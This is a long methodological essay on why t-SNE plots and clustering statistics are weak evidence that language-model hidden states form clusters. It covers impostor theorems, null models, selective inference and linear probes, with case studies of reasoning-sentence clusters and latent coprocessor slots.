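The factor exp(−*C* / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Only the difference between the squared distances matters, and it is 3 both before and after the addition. At a perplexity of about 11, 2σ² equals 1 in this example, so an affinity within a group is *e*³, or about 20, times an affinity between groups.

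The best layout is also the same for both datasets. It places all ten points of each group in one spot, with the two spots 4.37 units apart. The page affinity within a group is then 1 + 4.37², or about 20, times the affinity between groups. The page affinities match those of the data exactly, so the KL divergence is 0, the lowest possible value. This plot has a silhouette score of 1, whether the score in the original space was 0.5 or 0.015.

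The general result is Theorem 3 of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025). For any dataset divided into groups of at least two points, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original and for which t-SNE has exactly the same solutions at every perplexity. A solution here is any layout at which the algorithm could come to rest, including local minima. Corollary 4 shows that, for two groups of equal size, a single plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is an optimal layout for a series of datasets whose own scores take every value between 0 and 1.

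Hidden states could easily contain something like the extra coordinates, because each question has its own names, numbers and wording, which move its hidden state in ways that other questions do not share. In the first version of the example, the difference between groups accounts for three quarters of the squared distance between points from different groups (3 out of 4). In the second version it accounts for about 3% (3 out of 103). A t-SNE plot of the baker and umbrella questions would look the same in both cases. Hidden states often have thousands of dimensions, which is more than enough for the second version, since 400 points need at most 399.

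Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the impostor's t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many researchers do, breaks the exact cancellation. But in tests on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds, datasets with very different silhouette scores produced similar plots even after PCA. UMAP's plots of the cells and their impostor were also much the same, except that the groups were in different positions.

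The cancellation can also be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes that amount. This helps in cases like the PCA example above, where noise nearly hides the difference between two real populations. The impostor data also keep the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours as before. Someone could reasonably say that the two groups still exist in the impostor data, only faintly. The theorem does not refute this, but it does rule out judging the strength of the grouping by the width of the gap in the plot.

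### Nearly equal distances, added points and outliers

Because t-SNE can magnify faint differences, small changes to the data can produce large changes in the plot. Bergam and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that for any two layouts t-SNE could produce for *n* points, however different, there are two datasets, one for each layout, that have these layouts as solutions and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. They demonstrated this with 200 points at equal distances from one another, where changes of no more than 1% produced strikingly different pictures.

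Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, so distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. The t-SNE objective then gives little guidance on where to place the points. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that when all distances are equal and there are more than three or so points, the best two-dimensional layout puts every point in the same place. For a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere, with a fixed bandwidth, the best layout puts almost all the points in a tiny ball. Plotting software rescales its axes automatically, so a reader would probably not notice that the points had collapsed together.

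Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the mean of the data, t-SNE no longer showed the groups, while the PCA plot barely changed. This happens because, in high dimensions, points in a cloud are usually farther from each other than from the cloud's centre. If each entry has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cloud are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 units from the centre. When the two clouds are close enough together, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE assigns it much of their affinity.

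The same researchers tried this on embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, produced by the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 artificial points, each a blend of a cluster centre and a few random articles, could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Averaging tends to move a vector towards the middle of the data, so hidden states averaged over long, varied passages might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this.

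t-SNE also hides outliers. Each point's affinities to the others must add up to 1, however far away it is, so t-SNE always pulls an outlier towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, no t-SNE solution can separate one point from the others by a margin of more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice the margin was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other points, while PCA kept most of them apart.

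This matters when researchers use a plot to catch errors in the data. PCA is better than t-SNE for this, because t-SNE could place a single damaged prompt at the edge of an ordinary group even if its hidden state is very unusual.

### What the positive proofs guarantee

t-SNE would not be so popular if it failed all the time, and there are proofs that it works under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied the early exaggeration phase. They assumed that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10*nm*), where *m* is the size of the cluster. With suitable settings, each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball, and the less affinity there is between clusters, the smaller the ball. Two balls could in principle land in the same place, but with a random start this is extremely unlikely. The usual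 settings satisfy the proof's requirements up to roughly 20,000 points, which covers many plots of hidden states.

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives conditions under which t-SNE produces, with high probability, a picture in which every cluster is visibly separate. The clusters must be roughly spherical, and the distances between them must be large enough compared with their size.

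These proofs establish that if the data has well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. A researcher looking at a plot needs a proof of the converse, that if the plot shows clusters, the data has them. Linderman and Steinerberger say that in their setting the number of separate groups in the plot matches the number of clusters in the data, but they assume that the data is clustered, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

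The proofs are also consistent with the impostor result. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition concerns affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original data. If the original data meets the condition, so does an impostor whose distances are all nearly equal.

Real data may not meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on several datasets with known groups and found violations in every dataset. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster had affinities below Linderman and Steinerberger's threshold. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE may still work on the digits, although the proofs do not guarantee it.

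### Groups that t-SNE creates and groups that it misses

The impostor data has faint groups, but t-SNE can also break up data that has none. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) repeated a known demonstration with 2,000 points spread uniformly along a straight line. At a perplexity of 5, t-SNE cut the line into many separate pieces, and the location of the cuts depended on the starting layout of the plot. They also ran t-SNE on a square grid of 400 evenly spaced points, using a perplexity of 4 and nine random starts. All nine plots had small splits, and in two of them the grid broke into two well-separated pieces.

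These perplexities are low, but the study of small GPT-2 models used similar ones, so some of the gaps between points of different colours could be like the gaps in the line.

Running the algorithm longer, or keeping the run with the lowest loss, does not solve the problem. Haridas and Murray found that a random start gave a slightly lower loss on the line than a start from PCA coordinates, although the PCA start preserved more of the line's shape. Their partial explanation is that, if two conjectures they have not yet proved are true, the t-SNE objective for data with rotational symmetry has infinitely many distinct layouts at which all the forces on the points balance.

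It is less well known that t-SNE can also fail to show groups that exist in the original space. Yang and colleagues collected five datasets, ranging from 58,000 spacecraft sensor readings to 11 million simulated particle collisions. They could sort the points in each dataset so that high affinities fell mostly within groups, but t-SNE showed no major clusters in any of them. On the three smallest datasets, they varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and tried two other optimisation methods. These methods usually reached a lower loss, but the plots did not improve. Another projection method showed the groups clearly, even though its layouts scored worse on the t-SNE objective. The problem therefore seems to be mainly the objective rather than the optimisation.

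Linderman and Steinerberger's proof covers the usual settings only up to 20,000 points. All five datasets are larger than that, and far larger than most plots of hidden states, so this evidence is only suggestive for a plot of 400 questions. Still, it is enough to show that a single blob in a plot is weak evidence that groups are absent from the original space. This affects how to read negative results such as Duraipandian and colleagues' t-SNE plots of right and wrong answers.

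### How much of the neighbourhood survives

Even if the gaps between groups in the plot are unreliable, points that are close together in it may still be neighbours in the original space. Biologists have argued about this at length because they routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to plot the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells.

Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. They measured the mismatch by Jaccard distance, which is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no cells. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which means that fewer than about 14 of a typical cell's 30 neighbours in the plot were also its neighbours in the original data.

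Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells, then compared how thoroughly each method had mixed them. The methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP plots one seemed to mix them well and the other seemed to keep them apart. Researchers who compare plots of two language models and conclude that one separates its tasks better could be misled in the same way.

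They also trained a neural network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and reported that the elephant was about as faithful to the original data as t-SNE and UMAP by two measures. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances between and within cell types, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot belonged to its own type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and for PCA.

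Lause and colleagues seem right that the plots are not arbitrary. The cell types in their main comparison came from earlier clustering of the same data, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but a simulation with known types gave the same ranking. However, their results also confirm part of the criticism. Less than 40% of neighbours in the plots were also neighbours in the original space, and the silhouette score was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, as expected from the cancellation. They attribute the difference to how distances behave in high dimensions, and think preserving those distances in a plot may be undesirable. Even so, they advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis and recommend validating any finding in the original space.

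A better projection is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset as a network that links neighbouring points. For almost all networks of *n* points, the number of dimensions needed to keep linked points close and unlinked points apart grows at least in proportion to log *n*. This typically remains true when the network has pronounced clusters. If a reader must be able to recover every link exactly from a layout in ordinary Euclidean space, almost all networks need about *n*/15 dimensions, or 26 for 400 points.

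"Almost all networks" includes many that look nothing like real data, and hidden states may be much easier to flatten than a random network. Snoeck and colleagues also note that their result concerns local neighbourhoods, not the overall arrangement of clusters. A plot can therefore put most points in the right group but misrepresent which points within a group resemble each other.

### Checking a plot

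A researcher who has made the baker and umbrella plot can test it in an afternoon, starting by repeating the projection with, say, ten random seeds at perplexities of 5, 30 and 100. A group that splits or merges from one run to the next, as the grid did in two runs out of nine, is probably an artefact. It is also worth starting some runs from PCA coordinates, since this worked much better on the line.

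However, stability across perplexities isn't enough to show that groups in the plot exist in the original space. An impostor dataset has the same t-SNE solutions as the original at every perplexity, so its groups will be just as stable.

The researcher can also measure what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the plot are among its ten nearest in the original space. With 400 points, chance would give about 2.5%. If the share is low, readers should not interpret the fine detail of the plot. Another check is how often a question's nearest neighbours in the original space come from the same benchmark as the question. Neither measure can detect an impostor, because an impostor keeps the neighbours in the same order.

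To find out how strong the groups are, the researcher has to measure distances between the original vectors. For 400 questions there are 79,800 pairs, which a laptop can process in seconds. A histogram of the distances within and between benchmarks, or a grid of all the distances sorted by benchmark, would distinguish data with distances of 1 and 2 from data with distances of 10 and 10.149. Bergam and colleagues' grids for the cells and their impostor look quite different, although the t-SNE plots do not. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a software package that adds some of this information to the plot itself.

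The caption should also include the silhouette score, if the researcher computes it on the original vectors and not on the plotted coordinates. A low score doesn't prove that there are no groups. The two benchmarks in the PCA example are different populations, but they would score only about 0.009. To interpret the score, the researcher needs something to compare it with, such as the score of similar data built to contain no groups.

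## What counts as a cluster, and compared with what

If the two islands in the baker and umbrella plot pass every check on the projection, then the arithmetic and commonsense prompts lie apart in the original space. This establishes Faithfulness but not Clusters. A silhouette score alone cannot establish Clusters, because a single cloud with no groups can score higher than two real groups.

Papers use "clusters" for three different findings. Sometimes it means that hidden states with different pre-existing labels, such as benchmark names, lie apart. Sometimes it means whatever groups an algorithm returned. The Clusters premise requires a stronger finding, that hidden states form dense regions with emptier space between them.

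It is easy to test whether existing labels are separated. The researcher can shuffle the benchmark names among the 400 prompts a thousand times and count how often the shuffled names score as high as the real ones. If they almost never do, the two benchmarks differ. But passing this test doesn't show that there is a gap between them, because the round cloud with a blue half and an orange half would pass too.

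K-means also divides any dataset into *k* groups, whether or not there are gaps between them. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

HDBSCAN comes closer to the definition. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) describes how the algorithm adjusts the distances between points for local density, links the points into a tree, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of density thresholds. HDBSCAN labels points outside every dense region as noise. Its results still depend on the chosen settings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran it 11,760 times on text embeddings for 12 topics, varying two settings, and both affected the number of clusters.

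### What K-means does to a single cloud

If 400 points on a line are drawn from one bell curve, k-means with *k* = 2 splits them near the mean, where they are densest, so there is no gap between the two halves. The halves still have an average silhouette score of about 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 for the two real groups of ten points in the impostor example.

If each of the 400 points is instead assigned to a group by coin toss, the score is about 0. K-means scores higher than random partitions of the same cloud because it searches for compact groups. One of the tests in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compares its clusters with random partitions with the same group sizes, and even a cloud without any clusters would probably pass it.

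How well K-means does on a single cloud depends on the cloud's shape. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, measure a split by its cluster index, the variation within the groups divided by the total variation. For the best possible division of a Gaussian cloud into two, they prove that

cluster index = 1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)

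where λ₁ is the variance along the longest direction. On a line the index is 0.36, so one cut removes 64% of the variation. If the longest direction holds a tenth of the variance, the cut removes only 6.4%. A long, thin cloud therefore gives a more impressive partition than a round one, although neither contains clusters.

### Comparing with data that has no clusters

A better comparison is to run the same algorithm on data built to have no clusters, which is called a null model. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, works this way. Let *W*(*k*) be the variation left within the groups after a division into *k*. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note that *W*(*k*) tends to fall as *k* grows, so a low value means little by itself. The gap statistic measures how far it falls below expectation:

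Gap(*k*) = E\*[log *W*(*k*)] − log *W*(*k*)

Here E\* is the average over simulated datasets without clusters. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard software spreads the simulated points evenly through a box aligned with the data's principal directions. The original rule picks the smallest *k* for which Gap(*k*) ≥ Gap(*k* + 1) − *s*, where *s* allows for noise in the simulation.

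The bell curve shows why this works. Cutting an evenly filled line in half reduces *W* to 25% of its original value, but cutting the bell curve in half reduces it only to 36%. The gap statistic therefore falls by about 0.37 between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, and the rule gives one cluster. If the points formed two tight groups and the cut reduced *W* to 5%, the statistic would rise by about 1.6.

The box matches the range of the data in each principal direction, but not its covariance. SigClust, the method that Huang and colleagues improve, uses a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the data. The researcher

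1. divides the data in two with K-means and computes the cluster index,
2. estimates the variance along each principal direction,
3. simulates many datasets from a Gaussian with those variances,
4. divides each of them in two and computes its index, and
5. checks whether the real index is unusually low among the simulated ones.

This comparison can reveal groups even when the silhouette score is close to zero. In the earlier PCA example, two benchmarks lay 6 units apart along one of 1,000 directions, and their silhouette score was about 0.009. Splitting the data by benchmark removes 0.89% of the total variation, while the best split of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance removes 0.63%. With enough data, that difference is clear evidence of two groups.

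The comparison is harder with only 400 prompts, because the researcher has to estimate thousands of variances from them. Huang and colleagues show that in such cases the largest sample variances come out much too high. Using them unchanged makes the null model too easy to split into clusters, so the test is more likely to miss real ones. The original version of SigClust used a correction, but it could make the test find clusters that were not there when one direction had far more variance than the rest.

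A low index also doesn't prove that clusters exist, because SigClust defines a cluster as a sample from one Gaussian. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread data might not count as a single cluster under this definition. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) therefore compares the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be Gaussian.

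A study of Inka khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, illustrates the problem. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) found three clusters with a silhouette score of 0.062, somewhat higher than its first null model, a Gaussian with the same covariance, would usually produce. For the second null model, the researchers shuffled each measurement separately among the khipus, which keeps its skewed distribution but destroys any joint structure. The shuffled data had a higher average score, 0.259. The researchers attributed the difference between the real data and the Gaussian to the skewed measurements, not to clusters.

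SigClust can also miss groups. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example in which the test fails to confirm a division between a few outliers and the remaining points.

Another approach is to draw repeated subsamples, cluster each one, and check whether the same groups return. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes this as a popular way to choose the number of clusters. The approach assumes that a cluster which survives resampling is less likely to be an accident of the sample (*Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*). Stability helps rule out accidents, but it does not show that a gap separates the clusters. K-means will cut a long, thin cloud across the middle in almost every subsample, so the two halves will be very stable.

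The baker and umbrella prompts would probably pass all these tests, but no null model can show whether intermediate questions the researcher never collected would fill the gap.

### Testing groups on the data that produced them

Researchers who have found groups often want to confirm that they differ. An ordinary significance test works when the groups are benchmarks, since nobody used the hidden states to decide which prompt came from which benchmark. It is badly misleading for groups found by K-means, because K-means uses the hidden states to form them.

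When K-means cuts the earlier 400 points from one bell curve in half, the averages of the halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A t-test gives a value of about 26, where 2 is usually enough for significance. But the test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data, and K-means put the high values in one group and the low values in the other, so the averages had to differ.

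Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, show the same failure when some groups are real. They simulated two groups and ran K-means with three clusters, so it had to split one of the real groups. Across their simulations, a standard test wrongly found a difference between clusters with the same true mean in 85% to 100% of cases.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that the usual way of holding back half of the data doesn't remove the false positives either. They clustered one half, assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested for a difference between clusters in that second half. Assigning new points by location sorts them into high and low values again, so the second half has the same problem as the first.

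Their solution is to consider only the datasets from which the algorithm would have returned these same clusters, and to ask how often the averages would differ this much if the true averages were equal. The original version required the noise to be equal in every direction and the researcher to know how much there was. Chen and Gao removed both requirements, but their method needs more points in the two clusters than there are dimensions, so a researcher with 400 prompts would have to reduce the number of dimensions in the hidden states first.

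Even a valid test of this kind does not show that there is a gap between the clusters. If the true positions of the prompts vary smoothly from one end of the space to the other, the two ends still have different averages, and the test should detect that difference.

### Matching groups to labels

Researchers often compare the clusters an algorithm produces with labels they already have, such as problem types. The simplest measure of agreement is purity. Each cluster takes the most common label among its members, and purity is the share of all points whose own label matches their cluster's.

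Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* works through an example with 17 items, three labels and three clusters. The most common label in each cluster covers 5, 4 and 3 items respectively, so purity is 12/17, or 0.71. A high purity can be uninformative, because purity is 1 whenever every item forms its own cluster.

Purity is also 1 whenever all the prompts have the same label, however they are clustered. If every prompt comes from GSM8K, dividing them into twelve clusters gives twelve clusters that are each 100% GSM8K. If 90% of the prompts come from GSM8K, purity cannot fall below 0.9. Papers that report purity therefore need to report the share of the most common label as well.

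The adjusted Rand index avoids this by counting pairs and subtracting what chance would give. Let *T* be the number of pairs of items, *A* the number of pairs in the same cluster, *B* the number with the same label, and *S* the number with both in common. If clusters and labels were unrelated, *S* would be about *E* = *AB*/*T*. Then

adjusted Rand index = (*S* − *E*) / ((*A* + *B*)/2 − *E*)

A perfect match scores 1 and a chance match scores about 0. In the example with 17 items, *T* = 136, *A* = 40, *B* = 44 and *S* = 20, so *E* is 12.9 and the index is 0.24, much lower than the purity of 0.71. When all the items have one label, *S* and *E* are equal, so dividing them into several clusters scores 0.

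A high index means only that the clusters match the labels, not that the hidden states form separate groups. K-means can recover two labels almost perfectly from a single long cloud of points if each label fills one half of it.

### Twelve groups of reasoning sentences

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* shows how much researchers can learn from groups that may not be clusters. In the study, gpt-oss-20b played a small game, presented as text, in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The clustering analysis covers the 153,622 sentences of reasoning that the model wrote about 1,276 moves. The researchers sampled 25,000 sentence vectors, reduced them to 100 principal components that kept 77.84% of the variance, and rescaled each vector to length 1.

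HDBSCAN found more clearly separated groups than K-means, but it treated 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The researchers chose K-means with twelve groups partly because it assigns every sentence to a group. This is reasonable for tracking where sentences lie, but the groups are a partition, and most sentences may not belong to any dense region. The noise figure isn't conclusive, since it depends on HDBSCAN's settings and density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions.

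The researchers then asked whether the groups were related to the model's decisions. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model choose a move immediately, and they defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed again. One group, C10, accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at commitment. Some kinds of sentence become more common later in any piece of reasoning, so the researchers compared this figure with C10's share of sentences in matching positions from the same decisions, which was 5.9%. The difference was 8.1 percentage points, and the next largest for any group was 3.2.

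A second control concerned changes in the model's preferred move, which occurred in about 4.6% of sentences. The researchers shuffled these changes within each decision and found that four groups, including C10, occurred 1.33 to 1.65 times as often at the real changes as at the shuffled ones. These groups were more common both when the model switched from a best move to a worse one and when it switched back. The researchers reasonably conclude that the groups are related to revising a decision in general, not to detecting an error.

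These are good controls, and they show that the groups carry information about the model's decisions that a sentence's position alone does not. But they do not test whether the groups are clusters. If the sentence vectors varied smoothly and commitment tended to happen in one region of the space, k-means would still divide the space into twelve parts. One part would cover most of that region, and the researchers would find the same kind of excess.

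The researchers could test for clusters by drawing 25,000 vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the hidden states, rescaling them to length 1, and running K-means with twelve groups. If the real groups were no more compact than these, the number twelve would come from the researchers' choice, not from the model.

The groups also match the apparent content of the sentences only weakly. The researchers compared them with separate labels for what each sentence did, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between the groups and the labels was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means unrelated groupings and 1 means identical ones. The researchers therefore refer to the groups by number instead of naming them, a more cautious practice than in most of the studies described earlier.

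### Groups that lie apart but vary in the same directions

A silhouette score measures distance, and groups can be far apart without differing in other ways that matter. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of both distance and other differences. The study pairs a language model with a second network, the coprocessor, which reads the model's stored internal states and returns a fixed number of latent vectors. The model takes these as extra input before it answers.

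Each place in the list of latent vectors is a slot. If the coprocessor divides its reasoning into parts, one slot might handle an early calculation and another a later one. To look for this, the researchers grouped the vectors by slot, so the groups came from labels known in advance rather than from a clustering algorithm.

Besides the silhouette score, they calculated how far the slots share directions. They subtracted each slot's average from its vectors and found the smallest set of principal directions that explained at least 97% of the slot's variance. The overlap of slot *j* with slot *i* is then

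*H*ᵢⱼ = ‖*X*ⱼ*P*ᵢ‖² / ‖*X*ⱼ‖²

where *X*ⱼ contains the centred vectors of slot *j* and *P*ᵢ projects them onto the directions of slot *i*. This is the share of slot *j*'s variance that lies in slot *i*'s directions. The table gives the average over all pairs of different slots.

| Training | Silhouette score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training on web text | −0.169 | 0.987 |
| GSM8K, with a curriculum | 0.019 | 0.914 |
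| Countdown, four numbers | 0.453 | 0.938 |
| Countdown, with a penalty for similar slots | 0.99 | 0.55 |

After large-scale training, the slots were thoroughly mixed and varied in the same directions. The GSM8K curriculum replaced written steps with latent vectors in stages, as in Coconut. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the change from a negative to a positive silhouette score a "qualitative shift". Accuracy also rose, from 11.2% without the curriculum to 31.5% with it.

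The improvement in accuracy is large, but the shift in the silhouette score is doubtful. The reported overall score, 0.019, is close to zero and may be a mistake. Every slot contributes the same number of vectors, so the overall score should equal the average of the twelve slots' scores, which is about −0.03 according to the paper's appendix. Only the last slot has a positive score, and it is exactly 0.019.

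Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, produced groups that were fairly far apart but shared most of their directions. Cars on two parallel roads that run east, a kilometre apart, would form similar groups. They are easy to group by road, but once we subtract the average position on each road, they differ only in how far east they are, so the overlap is 1. If the roads crossed at right angles, the overlap would be 0, although the groups would share a centre and have a low silhouette score.

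A plot of the Countdown vectors coloured by slot might therefore show separate clusters, and a reader could easily conclude that each slot had its own job. The overlap weakens that conclusion but does not refute it. Although the paper treats high overlap as a sign of redundant computation, two slots can use the same directions to carry different information about a problem.

The overlap also needs a null model. For GSM8K, an average slot used about 161 of 768 dimensions, and a random set of that many directions would capture only about 21% of evenly spread variance. The researchers rightly conclude that the size of the subspaces does not explain the overlap, but variance in hidden states is seldom evenly spread. If the slots differed only by chance, the overlap would be about 0.97 or slightly more, because each slot's directions must capture that share of its own variance. By this standard,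 the slots' directions were indistinguishable after large-scale training and slightly different after training on GSM8K.

The penalty in the last row of the table directly pushed the slots in different directions, so their separation is unsurprising. The rise in Countdown accuracy with 16 slots, from 51.1% to 62.6%, is more interesting because the penalty did not reward correct answers. There was no systematic improvement on GSM8K.

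### Organisation without clusters

Someone who thinks that models organise their reasoning could accept all of this and still argue that organisation does not require clusters. A library that shelves its books by publication date is organised, even though its shelves have no gaps between periods. Hidden states might likewise vary smoothly with a problem's difficulty or the amount of arithmetic it needs.

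There is some evidence that hidden states can look mixed in a plot even when a linear classifier can separate them. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) collected hidden states from just before each numbered step in a model's written reasoning. In t-SNE plots of the early layers, states from different steps were heavily mixed. Yet a linear classifier could distinguish Step 1 from all the other steps with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and could do the same for Step 2 from the second layer onwards. The contrast is imperfect because the later steps accounted for much of the mixing in the plots. Still, a reader who relied on the plots would have underestimated how separable the steps were.

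So a model may still organise its reasoning even if its hidden states don't form clusters. But the absence of clusters undermines the narrower claims that researchers often draw from plots, such as the "numerical mode" and "commonsense mode" in the baker and umbrella example. If the states vary smoothly, the number of modes is just the *k* the researcher chose, and a slightly different *k* would have moved every boundary.

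Anyone who gives this reply also has to say what kind of order they expect. Otherwise any plot would support it, which was the problem with the two readings of gpt2-medium. A researcher who expects a smooth arrangement could predict, for example, that adding more arithmetic to the umbrella questions will move their hidden states steadily towards those of the baker questions. The prediction would be wrong if the states stayed where they were or moved in unrelated directions.

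## What a linear probe adds to a picture

The classifier that could tell Step 1 from the later steps was a linear probe. Researchers often train probes to find separations that, like this one, are hard to see in a t-SNE plot. But a probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, so its accuracy is weak evidence without controls.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe gives each entry of a hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted entries and compares the total with a threshold. For the baker and umbrella prompts, let *h* be the hidden state, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Logistic regression, the usual method, gives the probability that a prompt is an arithmetic problem as

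P(arithmetic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

The boundary where this probability equals one half is flat, which is why the probe is called linear. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for an arithmetic prompt and −1 for a commonsense prompt. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

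In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit the probe on 64% of the examples, choose λ on another 16%, refit the probe on both parts, and score it on the remaining 20%. They also rescale each entry of the hidden states using only the training examples, so no information about the test examples leaks into training.

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer, and reporting only the best test score can overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose a label has nothing to do with the hidden states, and a researcher tests probes from 40 layers on 100 questions. Each probe should score about 50%, but if their errors were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 61% on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on separate validation examples.

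A plot shows hidden states in two or three dimensions, and readers have to judge the separation by eye. A linear probe can use every dimension, and its score measures how well it classifies examples it was not trained on.

### When the plot and the probe disagree

Groups that overlap in a plot may be easy to separate in the full space. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of OLMo-2 models at the end of short instructions, such as one to give an adjective's antonym. They plotted the states for reworded versions of each instruction using linear discriminant analysis, a projection that uses the labels to find directions along which the groups differ. Straight lines could not separate the tasks in the plot, but a linear probe identified the task with over 98% accuracy on held-out examples.

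PCA plots can mislead in the same way. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) gives this warning about its own plots, which for one Llama model reduce 3,072 dimensions to 2.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used PCA to plot hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. True and false statements about cities formed separate groups, but in two more varied collections, one of them based on the CounterFact dataset, they overlapped at every layer. Gao and colleagues trained probes on the instruction-tuned version of the model, which at the best layer reached 99.5% on statements about cities and 88.6% on CounterFact. The two studies may have prepared the statements differently, but the overlap in the plot was a poor guide to how well a probe could separate true statements from false ones.

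A plot can also show separation where a probe finds none. LDA uses the labels, so when the data has more dimensions than points, it can find a direction along which all the blue points land on one spot and all the orange points on another, even if the researcher assigned the colours by coin toss. A probe tested on new points would then score about 50%.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used LDA to identify operations in written reasoning, then repeated the analysis without it, using only 8 principal components computed from the training data. The average ROC-AUC on held-out text was still between 0.846 and 0.908, so LDA had not created the separation.

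A linear probe can fail to detect structure that is visible in a plot. Suppose the hidden states form four tight, equal-sized groups at the corners of a square, with blue points at two opposite corners and orange points at the other two. No straight line can put more than three of the four groups on the correct side, so a linear probe could score at most 75%, although anyone looking at the plot could sort the points perfectly.

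### Why fit on the training data means little

If a study has 750 prompts and each hidden state has 5,120 entries, a probe's perfect accuracy on the 750 training prompts is no evidence that the hidden states are related to the label.

To see why, suppose each prompt has an arbitrary target *y*ᵢ of 1 or −1. Finding weights that satisfy *w*·*h*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for every prompt means solving 750 equations with 5,120 unknowns. If no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the targets are. A flat boundary can therefore fit all 2⁷⁵⁰ possible labellings, including one based on whether a prompt has an even number of letters.

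Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of the general result. For *p* points in general position in *N* dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

*C*(*p*, *N*) = 2 × Σ (*p* − 1 choose *i*), for *i* from 0 to *N* − 1

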